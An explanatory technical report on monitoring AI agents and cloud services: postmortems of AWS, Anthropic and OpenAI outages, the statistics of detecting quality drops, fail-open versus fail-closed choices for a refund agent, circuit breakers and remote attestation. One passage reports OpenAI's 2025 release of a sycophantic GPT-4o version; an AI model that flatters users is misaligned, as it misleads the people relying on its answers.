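Reports from requesters can also be wrong or incomplete. When many ZooKeeper servers were overloaded, their reports caused Panorama to label a healthy leader as faulty. In Lou and colleagues' comparison, a detector based on Panorama missed 15 of the 22 failures because the faults affected internal functions and requesters couldn't immediately see the effects. But it took about 7 seconds to catch one of the two failures that the watchdogs missed, so the two methods catch more failures together than either does alone.

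### An invalid response at AWS

Many fallbacks start only when a component returns an error or doesn't respond. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) describes one that failed for this reason. During the company's outage on 19 and 20 October 2025, the failure left customers unable to create, view or update support cases for almost three hours.

The Support Center had moved to another region as planned. AWS had designed it to bypass the subsystem it relied on for account information if that subsystem's responses were unsuccessful. During the outage, the subsystem responded, but with invalid information, and the Support Center locked out legitimate customers. If the subsystem had crashed, the bypass would presumably have let them in.

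A check with a known answer could catch this kind of fault. The Support Center might regularly look up a test account that should have access and use the bypass if the subsystem refuses that account. The shop's harness could have the same gap if it passes a customer to a human when the model times out but carries out any well-formed decision the model returns.

### Three bugs in the servers that run Claude

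In August 2025, some users of Anthropic's Claude models complained that the responses had become worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* attributes this to three bugs in the company's infrastructure.

The first bug began on 5 August and sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to the wrong servers, which Anthropic had set up for an upcoming option to read a million tokens at once. At first it affected about 0.8% of requests to the model. On 29 August, a routine change to the load balancing raised the share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. Routing was also "sticky", so a user sent to a wrong server would probably get the same one for the next message. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. Anthropic deployed a fix on 4 September.

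The second bug came from a wrong setting that Anthropic deployed on 25 August to servers with TPUs, Google's AI chips. It occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear. Some answers to English questions contained Thai or Chinese characters, and some code had obvious syntax errors. Anthropic reversed the change on 2 September.

A repair exposed the third bug. To choose the next token, the software first finds the most probable candidates. In December 2024, Anthropic noticed that its TPU version sometimes lost the top candidate because parts of the calculation used different numerical precision, and added a workaround. In late August 2025, engineers fixed the precision problem and removed the workaround, which had also been hiding this bug. A fast, approximate method of finding the top candidates sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only with certain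 batch sizes and model configurations. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next, and the bug's behavior changed when engineers switched on debugging tools. Anthropic confirmed the bug in Claude Haiku 3.5 and suspected it in Opus 3. It never reproduced the bug in Sonnet 4, but reversed the change there as well.

A server with any of these bugs would probably have passed the one-token health check that some model servers use. Anthropic also used benchmarks, safety evaluations, spot checks by engineers, and trial releases to small groups. According to the postmortem, the evaluations missed what users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations users hadn't submitted as feedback. The three bugs caused different symptoms on different platforms, so the complaints looked like random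 variation. When complaints rose sharply on 29 August, Anthropic didn't immediately connect them to that day's load-balancing change.

### Three changes around an unchanged model

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a second episode, in March and April 2026, in which faults in the harness affected users of Claude Code and two related products. This time the models and the servers running them were unaffected, so a test that sent requests directly to the model would have found nothing wrong.

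- On 4 March, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium, because long thinking sometimes made the program appear frozen. Its tests had shown slightly lower intelligence and much shorter waits on most tasks. Users preferred the higher setting, and Anthropic restored it on 7 April.
- On 26 March, Anthropic tried to make it cheaper to resume a session after an hour without activity, by clearing Claude's older reasoning once. A bug cleared it again on every later turn, so Claude kept working but gradually lost track of why it had made its earlier choices. Users noticed forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tools. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April.
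- On 16 April, Anthropic added an instruction to the prompt that limited the text between tool calls to 25 words and most final answers to 100. The instruction had gone through several weeks of internal testing without a drop in any of the chosen evaluations. Anthropic later removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, and one of these showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. It withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

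Tests missed a fault in only two of these cases. The tests of the effort setting showed a loss of quality, but Anthropic misjudged how much users would mind.

The reasoning bug is the clearest example of a false-healthy state. It got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated test, and Anthropic's own use of the product. It occurred only after a session had been idle for more than an hour, and two unrelated experiments also hid it. One ran only inside Anthropic. The other changed how the program displayed reasoning, which suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, even when staff tested the public version. Finding the cause took over a week.

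The evidence on the length limit is weaker. Anthropic doesn't name the evaluation that showed the 3% drop or say how large the evaluation was, and anyone who runs many evaluations will find a drop in some of them by chance. Two models showed the same drop, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

### Why the evaluations barely moved

Suppose a model passes 80% of 500 test tasks, with one request per task, and its success rate falls by 20 percentage points on misrouted requests. The 20-point drop is an assumption, since Anthropic doesn't say how much worse those responses were. The score would typically vary by about 1.8 points through chance alone (its standard error).

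| Share of requests affected | Expected drop in the score | Drop in standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8% | 0.16 points | 0.09 |
| 16% | 3.2 points | 1.8 |
| 100% | 20 points | 11 |

When 0.8% of tasks go to a wrong server, only four of the 500 are affected, and on average fewer than one fails because of it. At 16%, the fault causes 16 extra failures, but chance alone typically changes the number of failures in a run by about 9. Comparing two separate runs combines the noise of both, so a tester who accepts a 5% false alarm rate would detect the 3.2-point drop only about 36% of the time. The share reached 16% for just one hour, so a test at any other time would have had an even smaller drop to detect.

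An agent makes many requests per task, which increases its exposure. If 0.8% of requests go wrong independently, a task with 50 requests has a 33% chance of containing at least one bad response. Huang and colleagues found a similar effect in data-center networks, where one request may contact many servers. If it sends m messages and each takes one of n core switches at random, the chance that it crosses a particular switch is:

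1 − ((n − 1)/n)^m

With 4 switches and 20 messages this is 99.7%, so one faulty switch can delay nearly every request.

But an agent can also recover, for example by noticing that its code doesn't run and fixing it. If a third of the tasks contain a bad response and 5% of those fail as a result, the score drops by about 1.7 points, which is within one standard error. Self-correction is good for users, but it hides the fault from anyone who looks only at the final score.

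Better statistics can make a test more sensitive. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, run the old and new versions of a model on the same examples and apply a form of McNemar's test, which counts only the examples where the results differ. The standard error of the difference in accuracy is then:

√(p/N)

Here N is the number of examples and p is the share on which the two versions' results differ. For a model with 50% accuracy and a p of 10%, this standard error is about 2.2 times smaller than the one for two unrelated samples.

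With 25,282 examples, the method detected a 0.79-point drop in a small Llama model after a change meant to save memory. A drop that clear would occur by chance only about once in 59,000 tests. Kübler and colleagues also report detecting a 0.3-point drop in a larger model, but that result would occur by chance about 2.5% of the time, and they had tested more than a dozen variants.

They also found that some results change for harmless reasons. Running the same model again with the same command changed 1.3% of the results, and altering the hardware or serving software in ways that should make no difference changed up to 2.8%. The cause is tiny rounding errors that build up during the calculation.

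The 0.8% fault would have been very hard to find. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop of 0.16 points, with a 5% false alarm rate, a tester would need about 770,000 tasks in each of two separate runs. Comparing the runs task by task cuts this to roughly 50,000 if 2% of the results differ. But agents are less consistent than models that answer short questions, and if 20% of the results change from run to run, the number rises to about 480,000.

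A larger test can't help if it never triggers the fault. A benchmark that runs each task without a break would miss the idle-session bug whether it had 500 tasks or 500,000.

### Production tests and comparison with peers

After the 2025 bugs, Anthropic said it would run evaluations continuously on its production systems. This is necessary for catching misrouted requests, because a test sent directly to the right server can't detect that other requests go to the wrong one. However, a test on the production path still mixes results from good and bad servers, so with 0.8% of requests misrouted, the expected drop in score remains 0.16 points.

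Comparing groups of servers solves that problem. If the model passes 80% of tasks on one type of server and 60% on another, running about 65 tasks on each gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference. But the tester must choose the right groups. The misrouted requests were short ones sent to servers meant for long ones, and those servers may have handled long requests well. A test that sent each type of server only the requests intended for it could have missed the fault.

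In the autumn of 2025, users complained about Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports that OpenAI investigated even though the team had seen no immediate sign of trouble in its own use or its main product metrics. OpenAI tested each type of hardware separately, found slightly worse results on some older hardware, and removed it. The investigation found several smaller causes and no single large one. They included a bug that made the model switch languages mid-answer in fewer than 0.25% of sessions.

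A check for a specific symptom can find such a bug much faster than an accuracy score can. If a fault puts Thai characters into one English answer in a thousand, and they almost never appear otherwise, a program that scans 3,000 answers has a 95% chance of finding at least one affected answer. Anthropic now tests for unexpected characters before it deploys a change. But somebody has to know the symptom before they can test for it, and shortened reasoning has no symptom as obvious as this.

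To detect a change that reaches every server, such as the length limit in Claude Code's prompt, the operator needs some users who still have the old version.

### Gradual release and staff use

In a canary release, the operator gives a new version to a small group of users first and extends it to everyone only if that group's results look normal. The method works best when failures are frequent and produce errors. It can miss subtler faults because the group may be too small or the trial too short to reveal them.

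Suppose the shop gives a new version of its refund agent 5% of its 1,000 daily requests. If the share of correct decisions falls from 97% to 94%, the shop needs about 260 graded decisions for an 80% chance of noticing the drop. Collecting them takes about five days. An operator who looks only at the first hour would miss the drop and any fault that appears only after an hour of inactivity. Anthropic now plans to run changes that might reduce intelligence for a "soak period" before releasing them more widely.

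Splitting a release into many small stages can hide a fault that causes only a few failures in each. In a 2024 talk on how Azure deploys changes, Huang and colleagues explained that a watchdog in each cluster of machines stops a rollout when local failures pass a threshold. If the threshold is five failures and a bad update causes two in each of 500 clusters, no watchdog stops it, although it has caused 1,000 failures. Azure therefore also combines failure reports from the whole fleet and compares them with the timing of every update.

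The early group can also misjudge a release, since a trial that measures approval can favor a model that is too eager to please. In 2025, OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o with this fault, known as sycophancy. OpenAI later said that its evaluations had generally looked good and that the small number of users who tried the model had seemed to like it. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behavior was slightly off.

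OpenAI also moved all internal use of Codex to the same setup as its customers', and Anthropic said that more of its staff would use the exact public build of Claude Code. These changes remove differences such as the internal experiment that helped hide the reasoning bug. But they can't reproduce every customer's habits, and even tests of the public build had mostly failed to show that bug.

### Passive signals and user reports

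Operators can also look for faults in real traffic without sending tests. OpenAI trained models to predict whether users would keep using Codex, based on details such as the hardware, software version and time of day. The results gave some support to the finding about older hardware. Retention is a weak signal by itself, since people stop using a coding agent for many reasons, including having finished their work.

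Signals closer to the task may be more useful, such as the number of retries, the tokens used per task, or the share of cases that an agent passes to a human. They can expose faults that the agent recovers from, because recovery takes extra work. Claude Code's reasoning bug also made the system reprocess text it would normally have cached. Anthropic believes this explains separate complaints that users were reaching their usage limits too quickly. A sudden rise in the cost of resumed sessions might have revealed the bug without any need to judge Claude's answers.

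User reports came first in all three investigations, two by Anthropic in 2025 and 2026 and one by OpenAI. These reports are the closest equivalent to Panorama's evidence from requesters, but they are much noisier. A person who says that a coding agent "feels less intelligent" may have run into a bug or a harder problem. Anthropic began looking into reports in early March 2026 and at first struggled to distinguish them from the usual complaints.

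Reports are more useful when they include technical details. OpenAI changed its feedback command so that engineers could trace a reported conversation to the exact hardware that ran it, and the team began sorting through more than 100 issues a day. With enough reports, an operator can see whether they cluster on one type of server or began after a particular change. Linking feedback to conversations also requires access to private material, which was one of Anthropic's difficulties in 2025.

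### Wrong results without an error code

In Lou and colleagues' sample, 15 of the 100 failures were silent. The share is probably much higher for agents, because a language model nearly always produces a plausible answer. Panorama works largely because a failed request causes an exception or a timeout in the program that made it, but a refund that breaks the shop's policy causes neither.

User reports are also biased in this case. Customers will probably complain if the agent refuses a valid refund, but probably not if it gives them $40 they aren't owed. A shop that relied on complaints would therefore miss many of the mistakes that cost it money. Adjusting the agent after every complaint could make it steadily more generous.

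The shop may also discover the agent's mistakes late. Suppose a change to the prompt makes the agent approve 20 late refunds a day at $40 each. If the shop finds out from an audit 30 days later, it has lost $24,000. A program that compares each payment with the delivery date would catch the first one within seconds, so the shop should automate every rule it can check this way. The program can't check whether the kettle was really broken. The shop may learn that only when the customer sends the kettle back, if the shop asks for returns at all.

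Such delays also slow gradual releases. If the shop learns the correct result of a refund only after 30 days, a trial that needs five days' worth of decisions takes 35 days. A bad clause in a contract drafted by an agent may do no visible harm until the parties disagree about it years later. The agent's operator can't wait that long, and has to pay a lawyer to review a random sample of recent drafts instead.

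## What happens after a failed check

A program that compares each refund's date with the delivery date can catch the first late refund within seconds, but the shop saves money only if something then stops the next one. When an ordinary health check fails, it triggers an action, usually one of four. Each action suits a particular kind of fault, but a failed check rarely shows which kind has occurred.

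| Action | When it helps | When it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Restart the program | The fault is in its temporary state | The cause lies elsewhere, so the fault returns |
| Remove it from traffic | Other copies work and have room | The other copies are nearly full or share the fault |
| Replace the machine | The machine is damaged and a new one is available | The fault is in something every machine uses |
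| Alert an engineer | Someone can find the cause in time | The damage grows faster than a person can respond |

### How health checks can make an outage worse

Nolan (2022), in *Why Health Checks are Like Sidewalks*, describes two ways in which these actions turn a small fault into a large one.

The first, which engineers call the "Laser of Death", begins with a service that is busy but within capacity. Suppose ten servers share 1,000 requests a second, and each can handle 120. If one fails its check, the other nine get about 111 each. If a second fails, the remaining eight get 125 each, which is too many. They slow down and start to fail their own checks, and each removal adds to the load on the rest. Even one failure could start this, because load balancers don't divide traffic perfectly evenly. With nine servers left, one that gets 10% more than its share has 122 requests a second.

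The second is the "Killer Health Check", in which automation keeps replacing servers even though the fault is elsewhere. If a shared database goes down and every server's check depends on it, the automation destroys working servers and starts new ones that fail the same check. The new servers lack the old ones' full caches and open connections, so they can handle less traffic. Starting them also puts load on the systems that supply their configuration. Engineers who have forgotten about the automation may find that the machines they are examining keep disappearing.

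Both problems can prolong an outage after its original cause is gone. If a cache is empty, for example, every lookup goes to the database, which becomes overloaded and responds too slowly to refill the cache. Operators then usually have to cut traffic sharply and restore it in steps. Nolan recommends a quick way to turn health checks off, because checks that work well for occasional faults can do harm when most servers are failing.

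### Envoy's panic threshold

Envoy is an open-source program that distributes requests among servers. According to Envoy's *Panic threshold*, it normally sends requests only to available servers. If the available share falls below a threshold, 50% by default, Envoy automatically ignores the check results and sends requests to all the servers or to none, depending on its settings. If the operator has set up a backup group, Envoy tries that first.

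Sending requests to every server is a form of failing open, which means continuing to serve when the checks fail or can't be trusted. Failing closed means stopping service in those cases.

In the ten-server example, suppose six servers have failed their checks. The other four would each get 250 requests a second, about twice what they can handle, and would probably fail too. If Envoy instead spread the traffic over all ten, each would get 100, and the four working servers would answer 400 requests a second. The six failed servers may also recover if they failed only because they were overloaded.

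With the default threshold, Envoy would react late here, because the service is already overloaded once only eight servers are left. A threshold of 90% would work better. Envoy would then send requests to all ten servers as soon as two had failed, and the eight working ones would answer 800 requests a second.

Sending requests to none of the servers suits a service that tends to work completely or not at all. It takes load off failing servers, but also rejects requests that some of them could have answered.

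Failing open is wrong when the check identifies a server's role. In *All cluster endpoints are active despite health checks*, Lazovskiy (2023) described a group of database servers in which only the master passed the check, but Envoy kept using the standbys too. Someone on the mailing list suggested that panic routing was the cause and recommended setting its threshold to 0%, which turns it off.

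### The AWS load balancers on 20 October 2025

For hours during AWS's outage of October 2025, health checks took working servers out of service. The outage began late on 19 October, Pacific time, with a fault in the address records of DynamoDB, a database service that many other AWS systems use. Among other effects, this prevented AWS from starting new virtual machines.

Machines began starting again at 5:28 AM, but the system that configures their networks had a large backlog, and by 6:21 AM its updates were delayed. The load balancers' health-checking system put new machines into service before their network settings had arrived. Checks then failed even when the load balancer and the servers behind it were healthy.

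The health checks alternated between failing and passing, a pattern engineers call flapping. Each failure removed servers from the address records that customers' programs use, and the next success put them back. AWS's monitoring detected the problem at 6:52 AM.

The constant changes overloaded the health-checking system, which delayed its checks. The delays triggered an automatic failover that took capacity out of service in whole availability zones, AWS's term for separate groups of data centers within a region. Customers got connection errors if the remaining capacity was too small. For instance, if an application ran across three zones with its servers 70% busy, losing one zone would require the other two to run at 105% of capacity.

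At 9:36 AM, engineers turned off automatic failover. The healthy servers came back into use and the connection errors stopped. AWS turned failover back on at 2:09 PM, once new virtual machines were working normally.

The same failed checks caused Nolan's second problem in Lambda, the AWS service that runs short programs on demand. Starting at 7:04 AM, automation responded to the failed checks by terminating machines that Lambda used internally, while AWS still had trouble starting replacements. Lambda didn't have enough capacity again until 11:27 AM. In Redshift, a data-analysis service, automation tried to replace machines whose credentials had expired. The replacements couldn't start, so some customers' systems stayed unavailable. AWS finished restoring them at 4:05 AM the next day.

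AWS said afterwards that it would add a "velocity control" to limit how much capacity one load balancer can remove when failed checks trigger a failover. The limit reduces the damage when the checks are wrong, but doesn't make them more accurate.

### What restarting an agent repairs

A restart clears whatever an agent has accumulated during a session. If the refund agent confuses two orders early in a conversation and keeps returning to the wrong one, a new session with a fresh order lookup may fix the problem. But the mistake returns if the harness reloads the saved conversation after the restart.

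A restart can't fix a fault in the model, the prompt or the shop's policy. If someone typed "300 days" instead of "30 days" into the prompt, every new session starts with the same error.

AWS's *AGENTREL07-BP02 Enable automatic recovery from agent execution failures* advises operators to classify failures before responding. Retrying makes sense for temporary failures, such as a briefly overloaded model provider, but not for a rejected password or a denied permission, because the same call will fail again. For failures that persist, AWS recommends a fallback or human review. A refund that breaks the policy doesn't fit easily into this scheme because it produces no error to classify.

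### When every copy has the same fault

Moving work to another copy can show where a fault lies. In an example from Microsoft, customers' problems ended when a workload moved to a different copy, which showed that the fault was in the original copy but not what caused it. The shop could replay a failed refund request several times on the suspect copy and on several others. If only the suspect copy gets it wrong, removing that copy is enough.

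Usually, though, the copies share a model and a prompt, so they share most of their mistakes. Suppose the refund agent gets 3% of requests wrong. If its mistakes were random, two copies would both be wrong on only 0.09% of requests, and the shop could send every disagreement to a human. But if two-thirds of the mistakes come from requests that every copy gets wrong, both copies will be wrong on about 2% of requests, so adding the second copy doubles the cost and catches only a third of the errors.

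A panic threshold protects against bad checks, but it is dangerous when every copy correctly fails a check. Suppose the shop adds a test of refund decisions to each copy's readiness check, and a new prompt makes all ten copies fail it. Because no copy is available, Envoy's default settings make it ignore the failures and send requests to all ten, so the agent keeps paying wrong refunds.

When every server fails at the same moment, an operator has good reason to suspect the check or a shared dependency. When every agent fails at once, the cause may also be a real loss of ability. An operator can tell the difference by running the test on a saved earlier version of the agent that used to pass. If the earlier version now fails too, the test, the sandbox or the model behind both versions has probably changed. If it still passes, the problem is probably in the new version.

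Whatever the cause, removing all ten copies from traffic leaves no agent to answer customers. The shop needs to change the agent itself or what it is allowed to do.

### Microsoft's draft rules for failing agents

An agent's error budget is the number of failures its target allows. When an agent has used up that budget, Microsoft's draft on reliability engineering for agents offers four responses: an alert, a freeze on new deployments, a lower request rate, and a circuit breaker. The default is only an alert. A circuit breaker is software that blocks calls to a component after repeated failures. By analogy with an electrical breaker, it is "open" when it blocks calls, so opening it makes the system fail closed.

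By default, the breaker opens when a failure count reaches five. Each failure adds one to the count, and each success subtracts one, to a minimum of zero. If failures are independent, an agent that fails at least half its tasks trips the breaker within about 30 tasks on average. An agent that fails 10% of its tasks takes about 83,000 tasks on average, or 83 days for a shop with 1,000 requests a day.

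The error budget should catch slower damage, but the draft calculates it incorrectly. For a 99.5% target, it sets the budget at 0.005, a fraction of tasks. It then counts each failure as 1 and treats the budget as exhausted once the count reaches 0.005. One failure therefore exhausts the budget, however many tasks the agent has done. If the operator chose the circuit breaker as the response, the agent stops after its first failure.

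The shop can avoid this by multiplying the fraction by the expected number of tasks. At 30,000 requests a month, a 99.5% target allows 150 failures. A prompt error that spoils 10% of decisions would use up that allowance in 36 hours.

Microsoft's documents also differ on recovery. Under the draft, a person has to reset an open breaker. Microsoft's *Agent Reliability Engineering*, a tutorial for the same software, describes a breaker that lets one test call through after 30 seconds and resumes normal service if the call succeeds. That is reasonable for a lost connection, but an agent that gets 10% of refunds wrong would pass a single test 90% of the time. A manual reset after a more thorough test is safer when the fault lies in the agent's ability to do the task.

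Both methods depend on somebody recording the failures. The tutorial's sample code records a success whenever the agent finishes without a software error, so a shop that copied it would need to add its own check of each refund.

### Rolling back, switching models and narrowing permissions

If a fault began with a recent change, the quickest remedy is often to restore the previous version. Microsoft's *Automate rollback procedures* recommends doing this without waiting for a person's approval. Its triggers include responses that take 50% longer than the target and more than 1% of outputs in the wrong format. These are easy to measure, but they can miss errors such as a refund for the wrong order, which can arrive on time and in the right format. The stricter sample settings in Microsoft's *Agent SRE*, the page for its reliability software, trigger a rollback after any policy violation.

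To roll back an agent, the operator must have saved every part that affects its behavior. AWS says that change management should explicitly cover prompts, tools and models. The shop may not be able to restore the model if the provider has replaced it. An old prompt can also be out of date. If the shop has shortened its refund period from 30 days to 14 since that prompt was written, a rollback brings back the 30-day rule.

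Switching to another model helps when the fault is in the model or its provider. AWS's *AGENTOPS07-BP01 Implement automated response and recovery mechanisms* suggests a list of fallback models for when the main one is unavailable. It gives thresholds for cutting off a failing dependency, such as 50% errors within 60 seconds or five timeouts in a row, and for trying to reconnect every 30 seconds. It also warns against lowering quality without telling users.

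An agent running on a fallback model is a different agent, so the shop should test it on refunds before an outage. Switching models also wouldn't correct the mistaken "300 days" in the prompt, and the new model might follow it more closely than the old one did.

The third option is to let the agent keep working with fewer permissions. In April, Microsoft (2026) announced an open-source toolkit for controlling agents. *Agent Governance Toolkit* (mosiddi, 2026) explains that the software automatically restricts an agent when more than 1% of its actions violate policy. It sorts agents into four rings by a trust score from 0 to 1,000. Agents below 400 can only read data and work in a sandbox, while those at 400 or above can use the standard tools for their task.

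Without the payment tool, the refund agent can still look up orders, explain the policy and prepare each case for a human. The payment system should enforce the restriction, because a faulty agent may ignore an instruction not to pay.

The restriction is supposed to last until the agent recovers, but a week of correct order lookups is little evidence that it can handle payments correctly. The shop would have to test the agent's refund decisions in a sandbox before restoring the permission.

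### Handing refunds to people

People don't share the agent's prompt, but they are slower. If a refund takes a person six minutes, 1,000 refund requests a day take 100 hours, or 12 to 13 people on eight-hour shifts. A shop that introduced the agent to save on staff probably doesn't have that many people, but it can still assign payments to the people it has and leave simple questions to the agent.

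AWS's *AGENTOPS07-BP04 Implement break-glass operational runbooks* recommends written instructions for doing the agent's work by hand, with contacts, passwords and a rule for returning to normal. The instructions should be stored somewhere that doesn't depend on the agent's systems, or staff may be unable to read them during a failure. AWS suggests discussing the procedure every three months and practicing it twice a year.

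AWS also wants a clear trigger, such as an error rate above 50% for 15 minutes, so that operators don't lose time debating whether to act. That threshold is much too high for wrong payments. An agent that gets 10% of refunds wrong would never reach it, but 100 wrong refunds a day at $40 each would cost the shop $4,000.

### Stopping partway through a refund

Microsoft's toolkit includes a kill switch that ends an agent's work immediately. This is the right response when an agent is copying customer data to a stranger, but it can leave a refund half finished. Suppose the switch stops the agent after the payment system has paid a customer but before the harness has recorded the payment. When the agent restarts, it sees an open request and may pay again.

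AWS's *AGENTREL07-BP01 Design workflows in stages with incremental recovery* recommends dividing a task into stages, saving the result of each, and checking it before the next stage begins. After a failure, work resumes from the last completed stage. For a refund, the right way to stop depends on how far the agent has got:

| Point at which the agent stops | What the harness should do |
|---|---|
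| Before it has asked for a payment | Discard the decision and pass the case to a human |
| After it has asked, but before any reply | Ask the payment system whether the payment went through |
| After the payment, but before the record or the email | Record the payment and send a standard confirmation |

The second case needs the most care. If the shop gives each refund a unique reference and the payment system won't pay the same reference twice, the harness can safely repeat the request. Without these safeguards, retrying or falling back to a second payment provider could pay the refund twice.

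Ordinary code should carry out these steps, because the shop has just lost confidence in the agent's judgment.

Some systems try to reverse the completed steps instead. In mosiddi's example, an agent drafts an email, sends it and updates a customer database. If the last step fails, the software runs "compensating actions" in reverse order. It can delete a draft, but once the customer has read the email, it can only send a correction. Similarly, a shop can ask for a mistaken refund back, but the customer may not return it.

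### Failing open or closed, one action at a time

Large operators have made opposite choices about what to do when a check breaks. In June 2025, a fault in Google Cloud's Service Control, which checks requests against customers' quotas and other policies, caused errors across many Google products. In a report quoted by Willison (2025), Google traced the outage to a new quota check that lacked proper error handling. In a copy of the report posted by Ventrata, Google promised to make Service Control fail open, so that requests could still go through if a check broke.

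Microsoft's draft for agents, by contrast, requires the circuit breaker to block an agent if it can't determine whether the agent is safe to use.

Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, reported a third approach in May 2026. Where possible, its systems now "fail stale", using the last configuration known to work. Where that isn't possible, its teams have chosen between failing open and failing closed for each case.

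These choices differ mainly because the possible harms differ. A broken quota check that lets requests through may allow some customers to use too much for a while, whereas one that blocks them takes down thousands of businesses. An agent that can delete records or send money may do more harm by continuing than by stopping. The same agent can also have actions for which stopping does more harm, so one setting for the whole agent will be wrong for some of its actions.

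Suppose the refund agent has just failed its quality check. In the past, 70% of such failures came from a fault in the check, and 30% from a fault in the agent. A sound agent gets 3% of its decisions wrong and a faulty one 20%. The chance that the next decision is wrong is:

p = 0.7 × 3% + 0.3 × 20% = 8.1%

If W is the cost of a wrong action and D is the cost of making the customer wait for a human, the shop should hold the action when:

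p × W > D

Let each delay cost $2 in staff time and annoyed customers. The other costs below are also invented.

| Action | Cost if wrong | Expected cost of going ahead | Cost of waiting | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer a question about delivery times | $5 | $0.41 | $2 | Fail open |
| Pay a $15 refund | $15 | $1.22 | $2 | Fail open |
| Refuse a refund | $30 | $2.43 | $2 | Fail closed |
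| Pay a $40 refund | $40 | $3.24 | $2 | Fail closed |

The table includes refusing a refund because it is easy to mistake for the safe choice. Failing closed here means sending the decision to a human rather than automatically refusing the refund.

The formula also gives a spending limit, D/p. When the chance of error is 8.1%, the agent should pay refunds up to about $25 and pass larger ones on. If the shop confirms that the agent is faulty, p rises to 20% and the limit falls to $10. Even on a normal day, when 3% of decisions are wrong, the limit would be about $67, so the agent's usual limit of $100 is too high at these costs.

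However, the cost of waiting rises as the queue grows. If the shop holds 600 cases a day and its staff can handle 200, the queue grows by 400 a day. After five days it contains 2,000 cases, which would take another ten days to clear even if no more arrived. If the longer wait raises D to $5, the limit rises to about $62, and paying the $40 refunds becomes cheaper than holding them.

That calculation assumes customers keep sending the same kinds of request. People who discover that the agent has stopped checking delivery dates may send hundreds of false claims, and p would then be far above 8.1%. The shop therefore also needs a cap on total refunds, such as $1,000 a day while the check is failing. This cap is similar to AWS's velocity control, which limits how much capacity a bad check can remove. The payment system should enforce the cap so that it still works if the agent and its monitor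 fail together.

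## What a signed attestation proves

Health reports usually stay inside one company, but an attestation has to convince an outsider, such as a shop that can't inspect its vendor's servers. A digital signature shows who made the statement but doesn't prove that it is true. To judge that, the outsider also needs to know what the signer examined.

### The roles in remote attestation

Computer security has a standard vocabulary for this problem. Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, which the IETF published in January 2023, describe how one computer can learn what state another is in. They define three main roles:

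- The attester produces evidence about itself, such as signed fingerprints of the software it is running.
- The verifier checks the evidence and issues an attestation result.
- The relying party reads the result and decides what to do, under its own rules.

A fingerprint, or hash, is a short string that a program computes from a file. Changing one character of the file changes the string. The verifier gets the expected fingerprints, called reference values, from someone who knows what the software should be. It also needs an endorser, typically the hardware maker, to vouch for the part of the attester that does the measuring.

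The part that takes the measurements should be separate from the software it measures. When a device starts up, for example, code in read-only memory takes a fingerprint of the next program before running it, and that program does the same for the operating system. A tampered operating system then can't change a fingerprint taken before it started.

One use of attestation in the architecture closely resembles a liveness check. A watchdog in protected hardware reboots a device unless the watchdog regularly receives fresh attestation results. This stops malware from holding the device hostage by blocking reboots.

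### One exchange for the refund agent

Birkholz and colleagues give the example of a bank's system that refuses to deal with any system not known to be in a good state. The shop could apply the same rule to refunds. Suppose a vendor runs the refund agent on its own servers, while the shop controls the payment system. The shop has approved version 12 of the agent and given that version's fingerprints to a verification service.

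1. The agent asks for a $40 refund, and the payment system replies with a random number.
2. A protected part of the vendor's server takes fingerprints of the harness, the prompt and the tool list, and notes the name of the model. It signs all of this together with the random number, which shows that the evidence is new.
3. The payment system forwards the evidence to the verifier. The verifier checks the signature, using the chip maker's endorsement, and compares the fingerprints with those of version 12.
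4. The verifier signs a result confirming that the server is running version 12.
5. The payment system applies the shop's rule, which is to pay up to $100 for version 12 and send everything else to a human.

In the "background-check" model, the relying party consults the verifier each time. In the "passport" model, the agent obtains a result in advance and presents it to whoever asks. This is faster and works when the verifier is offline, but the result is older. *Security Goals and Use Cases for Integrating Remote Attestation* (Mihalcea, 2026) calls for protocols to support both. It also calls for fresh evidence just before a high-impact action such as a payment, because evidence reflects only the moment it was collected. A related IETF draft notes that an agent's model, tools and prompt can change independently of the installed software, and usually change more often than the underlying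 platform.

The exchange proves which software is running, but not how well it handles refunds. Suppose version 12 already had the "300 days" typo in its prompt when the shop approved it. Every fingerprint matches, all five steps succeed, and the agent refunds a kettle that arrived 45 days ago. If the vendor then corrects the typo, the fingerprint changes, and the payment system rejects the corrected agent until the shop approves it. Birkholz and colleagues acknowledge this limit when they write of systems in a good state "for some value of 'good'".

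### What the proposals for agents sign

Many proposals for AI agents also sign a description of the software. *Entity Attestation Token (EAT) Profile for Autonomous AI Agents* (Messous, 2026) covers the model's parameters, the origin of its training data and its rules for data access, but leaves prompts and tools for future work. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (Nagabhushanaradhya, 2025) adds the agent's provider, model and capabilities to the tokens that websites use for logins. Each capability is only a label, with no success rate or test conditions.

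Four proposals from 2026 go further. Zhou ties an agent's certificate to its tools, and *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* also checks the agent's prompt. *AgentDID* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) signs benchmark scores, and *TessIndex* (Goenka, Pathak and Asthana, 2026) signs the result of an example task.

| Proposal | What the signature covers | Who signs | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou | The model and the exact set of tools | An authority above the agent in a chain that starts with people or organizations | Fingerprints of each tool's code or public description |
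| *ATI* | The model, the tools and the prompt | The organization that runs the agent | A report from the agent's own host |
| Xu and colleagues | A benchmark score | An issuer that the reader trusts | The issuer's own benchmark run |
| Goenka and colleagues | A pass on one task | A group of verifiers | Records of the task, run in protected hardware |

### Certificates that depend on the tools

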